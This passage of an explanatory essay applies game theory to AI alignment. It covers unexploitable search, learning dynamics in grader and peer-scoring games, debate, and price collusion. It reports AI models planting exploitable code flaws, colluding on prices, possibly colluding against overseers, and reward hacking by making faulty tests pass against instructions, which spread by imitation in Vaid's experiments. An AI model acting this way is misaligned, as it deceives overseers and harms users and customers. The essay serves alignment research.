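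Collina and colleagues simulated small games with up to six advisers and searched for the worst equilibrium for the user among those without randomized strategies. The user's payoff never fell below the predicted limit, though it sometimes equaled it. They also let the advisers take turns improving their strategies. In the game based on movie ratings, about a quarter of the adviser groups reached a better outcome this way than the worst equilibrium.

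Larger games may be much harder for advisers to solve. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Hossain and colleagues that, when several advisers act at once, even finding one adviser's best response is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The theorem describes the user's payoff in equilibrium, which advisers may never reach if they can't find their best responses. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to markets with many users and finds that when providers can personalize their models, competition for each user forces them to reveal everything they know.

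### When many outputs earn the same reward

Even if every equilibrium earns full reward, the reward may not determine what the model does. Like the debater that chose its evidence to serve a hidden aim, a model that writes code could choose, among solutions that reviewers rate equally highly, one with a weakness that it can exploit later. Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving proposed a game to prevent this in *Unexploitable search* (2025). For each task, it works as follows:

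1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, the model doing the task, produces an output.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't flag the output, Alice wins.
4. If the rule does flag it, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and isn't flagged.

Suppose n outputs earn full reward and Alice picks one of them. Bob's best strategy is to flag all but one, which he chooses at random, so Alice wins only if she picks that one. If she favored some outputs, Bob would leave one of her less likely choices unflagged. In the only equilibrium, Alice therefore picks each output with probability 1/n, which leaves her no freedom to pursue a hidden aim.

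Pfau and Irving conclude that these random outputs are mostly harmless by assuming that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar reward. They infer that at least half of Alice's outputs are good, but this follows only if each bad output is matched with a different good one. Suppose a program has ten places where the code can be either safe or subtly flawed, and reviewers can't tell the difference. That makes 1,024 versions with the same reward, and only one has no flaws. Every flawed version can be repaired into that one, so a good alternative always exists, but Alice writes it less than 0.1 percent of the time.

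The game could even make a safe model worse. If Alice always wrote the flawless version, Bob would flag it and she would lose every time. A commenter on *Unexploitable search* similarly argued that the game would reward a model for harmful outputs about half the time, even if the model would otherwise have produced none.

Random choice does protect against plans that require several outputs to fit together. Suppose a plan requires a model to plant a flaw in one particular place in each of ten programs. A model that chooses freely can do this every time, but if it has to choose at random, all ten flaws appear together only once in 1,024 attempts on average. In reply to the commenter, a defender of the proposal said the game could plausibly stop a model from making many flaws serve the same aim, but doubted that it could keep the total rate of flaws such as backdoors low. The defender also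 expected harmful outputs to be rare among those with high rewards, in which case choosing at random would usually be safe.

Training Alice to choose at random would also be difficult. In the example with 1,024 versions, she wins only one game in 1,024 even at equilibrium, so she learns little from each game. Pfau and Irving suggest restricting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express. Alice would then need to vary only features such a prompt can describe, not details such as variable names. This restriction replaces the uniform equilibrium with a different one, and they say it isn't clear how well the game would work for players with limited computing power. They also warn that Alice and Bob might collude if they shared a misaligned goal.

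The commenter preferred a KL penalty that keeps the model close to how people would continue partly finished work. This discourages strange outputs directly instead of making the model choose at random among them. But it would hold the model back on tasks where it could do better than people, and developers would need to keep collecting human examples during training.

In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI listed a formal definition of unexploitable search and experimental tests of it as open problems. Pfau and Irving say they would be convinced if developers first trained a model to write code with vulnerabilities, then trained it on the game and found that the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal.

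## Which equilibrium training reaches

Few reward designs make every equilibrium good, so the result usually depends on which equilibrium training reaches. A model in training doesn't need to understand the game, unlike the players game theorists often imagine, who work out an equilibrium by reasoning about one another. The learning algorithm makes higher-reward outputs more common, and which outputs those are depends on how the other models are behaving at the time. Early behavior can therefore decide which equilibrium the models reach.

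Suppose a developer trains a large population of graders and pairs them at random. Each grader can check an answer carefully or approve it without looking. A grader that checks gets a reward of 3 if its partner also checks and 0 otherwise, perhaps because it takes two graders to reject an answer. A grader that approves without looking gets a reward of 2 whatever its partner does. If a share p of the graders check, the average reward for checking is 3p, which is more than 2 only when p is above two thirds.

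It is an equilibrium for everyone to check and also for everyone to approve. Checking together pays more, but that doesn't make training go there. In a standard model of learning called replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. Here that gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3p − 2)

which is negative below two thirds and positive above it. In a version with separate steps, each update multiplies the ratio of checkers to approvers by e^(3p − 2). A population that starts with 60 percent checkers has 3 percent after five updates. One that starts with 70 percent has 91 percent.

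At exactly two thirds, both strategies earn 2, so this mixture is also an equilibrium. But it is unstable, because any small disturbance grows until everyone checks or nobody does. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) argues that designers of peer scoring should look for stable equilibria, because learning moves away from an unstable one after any small error.

### When the reward for honesty fades

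Some mechanisms remove bad equilibria by relying on players to avoid weakly dominated strategies. A learning algorithm just makes these strategies rarer when they earn less, which happens only in some situations. If those situations become rare soon enough, the strategies survive.

For example, in the town planner's mechanism, Rita can choose top, which keeps the park, or bottom, which gives a café if Sam chooses right and a car park if he chooses left. Sam's office is staying, so the planner wants the café and left is weakly dominated for Sam. Each resident gets 2 points for their favorite use of the land, 1 for their second choice and 0 for their last. If Rita chooses top with probability t and Sam chooses right with probability r, then on average right earns Sam 1 − t more than left, and top earns Rita 1 − 2r more than bottom.

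Under replicator dynamics, r grows at the rate r(1 − r)(1 − t) and t at the rate t(1 − t)(1 − 2r), so r(1 − r)/t stays constant. If Rita starts at t = 0.9 and Sam at r = 0.2, this ratio is 0.178. Rita moves toward always choosing top, and as she does, Sam's reward for choosing right shrinks. His r stops rising at 0.23, and the planner gets a park forever. If Rita starts at t = 0.5 instead, the ratio is 0.32. Since r(1 − r) can't exceed 0.25, t never rises above 0.78. Sam keeps learning, r passes one half, Rita switches to bottom, and the planner gets the café.

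Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, proved that the same thing can happen in a much more general mechanism, designed by Tomas Sjöström. At least three players each report their own preferences and those of their two neighbors. Players get nothing if their report about a neighbor contradicts that neighbor's own report. What players report about themselves affects their own payoff only when the others' reports disagree completely, and honesty is then best, so lying about oneself is weakly dominated. Once everyone is honest about themselves, lying about a neighbor is strictly dominated, which leaves only truthful reports.

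Learners may agree on a false set of preferences before they have learned to be honest about themselves. From then on their reports rarely disagree completely, so honesty earns almost nothing extra. Cabrales and Ponti show that learners can reach a false consensus on any set of preferences, even if every possible message is in use at the start. Their result covers all monotonic dynamics, in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster, but not best-reply dynamics, in which players move toward the best response at full speed however small its advantage. Best-reply dynamics always lead to the truth in this mechanism. AI training is probably closer to the monotonic kind, because a tiny difference in reward usually produces a tiny update that noise can swamp.

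Strict dominance is safer because the difference in reward never shrinks toward zero. If honesty always earns at least δ more than a lie, replicator dynamics shrink the ratio of lies to honest reports at least as fast as e^(−δt), whatever the other players are learning. With a bonus of 0.5, that ratio falls by a factor of about 22,000 in 20 units of time. The other players then face an almost entirely honest partner and can start to unlearn lies that earned more reward only against a dishonest one.

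Weak dominance is sometimes enough to rule out a strategy. *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives conditions under which monotonic dynamics remove such strategies, and applies them to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions. A designer who relies on weak dominance would have to show that the training game meets conditions like these.

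### Learning without regret

Another way to predict the result of learning is to assume only that each player does well in hindsight. A player's *external regret* is how much more it could have earned by making the same choice every time. Its *internal regret* is how much more it could have earned by replacing one of its choices with another every time it came up. Many learning algorithms drive one or both toward zero on average.

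Low regret doesn't imply Nash equilibrium. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution and privately tells each player its part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by disobeying after hearing its part. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by committing to a fixed strategy before hearing it. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the record of joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if all players have low internal regret, and the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria if they all have low external regret.

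In the checking game, suppose two graders both see a coin toss, check after heads and approve after tails. Neither gains by departing from this, so it is a correlated equilibrium, with an average payoff of 2.5. It isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because graders that chose independently would sometimes choose differently. In training, anything both graders can observe, such as the length of the answer, could serve as the coin.

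A coarse correlated equilibrium can even include strictly dominated actions. Suppose the graders have a third option, skimming, which always pays 1.5, and checking pays 0 against a partner that skims. Skimming is strictly dominated because approving always pays 2. If both graders check the same half of the answers and skim the other half, they average 2.25. Always checking would have earned 1.5, always approving 2 and always skimming 1.5, so neither grader has any external regret. Each does have internal regret, because replacing every skim with an approval would have raised its average to 2.5. Replicator dynamics would eliminate skimming, which the absence of external regret alone doesn't guarantee.

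*Correlated equilibrium implementation* addresses this weakness by designing a mechanism in which every correlated equilibrium gives the desired outcome. It proves that, for a rule with one desired outcome per state, such a mechanism exists if and only if the rule is Maskin monotonic. The result requires at least two players, all of whom know the state, and a designer who can use lotteries and money payments. Each player reports everyone's preferences twice. One report proposes a state, and the other can challenge proposals and provides evidence about who lied. A player whose proposal is successfully challenged pays a fine larger than any possible gain from the lie. In equilibrium, there are no challenges or fines.

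The paper includes a simulated trade between a buyer, who values a good at 12 or 20, and a seller, whose cost is 2 or 8. The buyer's true value is 12 and the seller's true cost is 8, and the designer wants them to trade at a price of 10. If they both reported a cost of 2 instead, the price would be 6 and the seller would lose 2. The seller can challenge that report and sell only half the good for 3, which reduces the loss to 1. A seller whose true cost was 2 would make 4 from the full sale and 2 from the half, so they wouldn't challenge.

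Both players started with random messages and learned by regret matching, in which a player chooses each message with probability proportional to how much more the player would have earned so far by always sending it. They settled on the truth after about 200 rounds. They took at least 2,500 rounds with a mechanism designed for Nash equilibrium, and about 5,000 with a version that accepts a small chance of the wrong outcome.

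This is the closest implementation theory has come to a guarantee about learning, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the good result in the simulation. The theorem covers correlated equilibria, while the regret-matching rule that the paper describes reduces external regret, which guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. The simulation also covers only a single state of a small game, and its players know what every alternative message would have earned, whereas a language model in training normally learns only the reward for the output it produced.

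### Learning to debate

In debate, low external regret gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose again that a correct answer always wins and that Bob can expose a wrong one with probability at least s. If neither debater's average external regret over training exceeds α, the argument for approximate Nash equilibria still applies, and Alice is wrong at most a fraction 2α/s of the time. This bound is an average over all of training, so the final version of Alice may be less accurate than the average.

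Regret that low is hard to reach when a move can be any piece of text, because standard algorithms do work in each round that grows with the number of possible moves. Chen and colleagues assume access to an "oracle", a system that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, and they have an AI model in mind for this role. They prove that if the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before it chooses, one algorithm can keep both kinds of regret down to about √(T log N) over T rounds, where N is the number of moves. If the oracle gives exact best replies instead, efficient algorithms can still have regret on the order of √N.

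Because regret depends on the logarithm of N, far fewer rounds are needed. If each statement is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but its natural logarithm is only 693. Average regret then falls to 0.01 after about 7 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. With s = 0.5, at most 4 percent of Alice's answers over that period would be wrong. However, the oracle has to find the best of all possible statements. A model that can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument doesn't meet this requirement, and low regret compared with the moves it can find doesn't show that it would have lost by lying. In small experiments with debating language models, Chen and colleagues found that adding noise improved the outcome in some scenarios.

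The type of equilibrium also affects how hard it is to learn. Li and colleagues write that training toward dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable than training toward a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Bob's best reply can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the results on strict dominance. If honesty is always a debater's best strategy, the debater gets a consistent training signal even while its opponent is still changing.

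### Learning under peer scoring

Peer scoring has had more study of this kind. In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016), Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes compared payment rules by their basins of attraction. The basin of honesty is the set of starting points from which learning leads to honesty. They used some hand-made test cases and others estimated from how students graded one another's work in large online courses.

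In one of the hand-made cases, items are split evenly between two types. A grader sees the signal "0" for 80 percent of the first type and "1" for 90 percent of the second. If the rule rewards only agreement, two honest graders match 75 percent of the time, and an honest grader matches a partner who always reports "1" 55 percent of the time. In a population with only these two strategies, honest graders therefore score higher only if at least 69 percent of graders start out honest. In the simulations, populations that started at least half honest could still end with everyone giving the same report.

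Shnayder and colleagues also tested a rule that pays nothing for unanimous reports, so unanimity is not an equilibrium. Learning still moved to points very close to unanimity, and a designer who listed only the equilibria without randomization would have missed these points. The rules that compare agreement across several tasks did much better. With two possible signals, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule led to honesty from every starting mixture of honest graders and graders that always give the same report.

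That result depends on which strategies the simulation includes. Shnayder and colleagues left out inverted reports, which they considered unnatural. They also gave graders only the signal to report on, so the simulations couldn't show whether graders would learn to judge by length instead.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study two learners that adjust after every task. They first prove that, for any payment rule based on a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret algorithms never settle on honest reporting. The learners can follow a prearranged list of verdicts regardless of what they see, with the list chosen so that neither has any regret.

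Their positive result concerns a sequential version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. A learner gains 1 point if its report matches its partner's report on the same task, and loses 1 if it matches the partner's report on the previous task. Each learner can be honest, invert its signal, or always give one of the two reports. If it always reports "1", it gains a point whenever the partner reports "1" and loses it in the next round, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and inversion always sum to zero, so at any time at least one of them is no more than a point behind constant reporting. Learners that choose by accumulated reward therefore keep trying one or the other. Eventually, by chance, the same one is ahead for both learners, and from then on it earns both of them more reward.

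Feng and colleagues prove that such learners end up both honest or both inverted with probability 1 if they have two positively correlated signals and stop trying inferior options quickly enough. They added the last condition in a revision, after a reader found a problem in the proof. They also caution there that their simulations don't verify the theorem, because the simulated signals didn't meet its assumptions. Nothing in the corrected theorem favors honesty over inversion. Starting with a mostly honest model would probably make honesty more likely, but the theorem assumes learners that treat all four options alike.

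### Prices that stay high

The best-known case of learning systems settling into a bad equilibrium comes from markets. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 16 and its rival earns 2. If they compete for a single day, each earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. If they compete every day, they can also keep prices high by switching permanently to the low price if either undercuts. A seller that undercuts then gains 6 once and loses 4 on every later day. High prices, which are bad for customers, are therefore an equilibrium as long as each seller values each day's profit at least 60 percent as much as the previous day's.

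Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can find such patterns. Their independent programs used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each action will eventually earn, and learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of these prices depends on the timing of moves and on what the sellers can observe. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that such programs often need long training and may be open to exploitation by competitors.

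Language models can set prices from written instructions without that training. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine of them and found one that kept prices above the Nash level with both two and three sellers. *Institutional AI* also describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with a lasting memory divided markets between themselves without communicating directly. Most such studies use identical or nearly identical sellers, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out, so it is less clear what happens when firms use different models. The similarity between sellers makes these studies more relevant to AI oversight, since a developer may well use two copies of one model.

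The Q-learning result is stronger evidence about which equilibrium training reaches. Those programs started without any habits and learned only from their own profits, in a kind of game known to have both competitive and collusive equilibria. A language model may already tend to set high prices because of its earlier training. To show that two such models are in a collusive equilibrium, a researcher would have to retrain or replace one of them and find that no other pricing strategy increased its profit.

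### Cheating that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied behavior that looks similar but works differently. In 17 experiments, 20,111 language model agents were given programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

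Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat (34 percent) cheated themselves. Results varied greatly by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

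In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest programs, unlabeled, of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

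These results show imitation, not several equilibria. The models' weights never changed, so no agent learned from reward. Whatever the other agents did, a cheat passed the faulty test and honest code failed it, so the agents had nothing to coordinate on. They may have copied a method that worked, or taken the "accepted" label as permission. The effect was also mostly limited to what an agent had just read. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a separate test, new agents received only written notes from an earlier agent. They cheated 39 percent of the time when the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 percent when it had seen an empty record.

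Imitation could still affect which equilibrium training reaches, because training can reinforce only what the models do. If a developer rewarded these teams for passing the visible tests, imitation of one early cheat could fill the next batch of training data with cheats, even if the model rarely cheats when working alone. In the checking game, a shared record of careless approvals could lower the share of checkers from 70 percent to 60, and reward would then push the models the rest of the way to careless approval.

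### What a developer can change

A developer can influence the result most directly through the starting policy. They can first train the graders on answers with known verdicts, measure how often the graders check, and only then reward them for what they do together. Shnayder and colleagues' simulations support this, and so does majority-vote training, in which the model tends to settle on the answer that was most common at the start. The developer can also move the threshold by changing the rewards. If the reward for checking together were 4 instead of 3, checking would take over from any starting share above one half.

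The order of updates matters when the players start with different strategies. Suppose grader A checks 90 percent of the time and grader B 50 percent. If the developer trains B first, checking earns it 2.7, more than the 2 it gets for approving, so B learns to check and A follows. If the developer trains A first, checking earns it only 1.5, so A learns to approve and B follows. Training both graders as one network changes the result again, because each update shifts the rate of checking for both graders at once. If that rate is p, the average reward per grader is 3p² − 2p + 2, which rises with p once p is above one third. Shared training then favors checking in this game, where honesty earns the most, but it favors lying in games where a joint lie earns more. The best evidence on order comes from prover-verifier games, where Anil and colleagues proved that letting the verifier commit first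 removes the bad equilibria.

Exploration works well against equilibria that survive only because some situation never comes up. Cabrales and Ponti analyzed an example of Sjöström's mechanism in which two people report on the preferences of a third. It is an equilibrium for those two to agree on a false report as long as the third person is honest about themselves at most three sevenths of the time. Cabrales and Ponti then added a small, steady stream of newcomers who don't respond to payoffs. Half the newcomers in the first two roles were honest, so the two reports sometimes disagreed, and honesty again benefited the third person. This dislodged the false consensus as long as at least about 2.2 percent of the newcomers in the third role were honest.

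Exploration does little to move graders away from approving in the checking game, because approving is strictly better against a partner that approves. If graders that have learned to approve make 10 percent of their choices at random, a partner checks only 5 percent of the time. Checking is the better choice only when the partner checks more than two thirds of the time.

Including partners that always check can let training succeed from a lower starting rate of checking. If a share f of the partners are these fixed checkers and the graders in training check with probability p, checking earns more when f + (1 − f)p is above two thirds. With 20 percent fixed checkers, training succeeds from a starting point of 60 percent, which would otherwise lead to universal approval. Once the trained graders check more than two thirds of the time, the developer can remove the fixed checkers. But graders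 that have already learned to approve everything would need more than two thirds of their partners to be fixed checkers.

The evidence for honest partners among language models is more mixed and comes from experiments on imitation rather than training. In Vaid's networks, a quarter of the agents were planted to be honest. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30 percent. Honest agents that stayed silent may have increased cheating. In another experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Timing also mattered. With a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82 percent cheated if it already marked the cheat as accepted.
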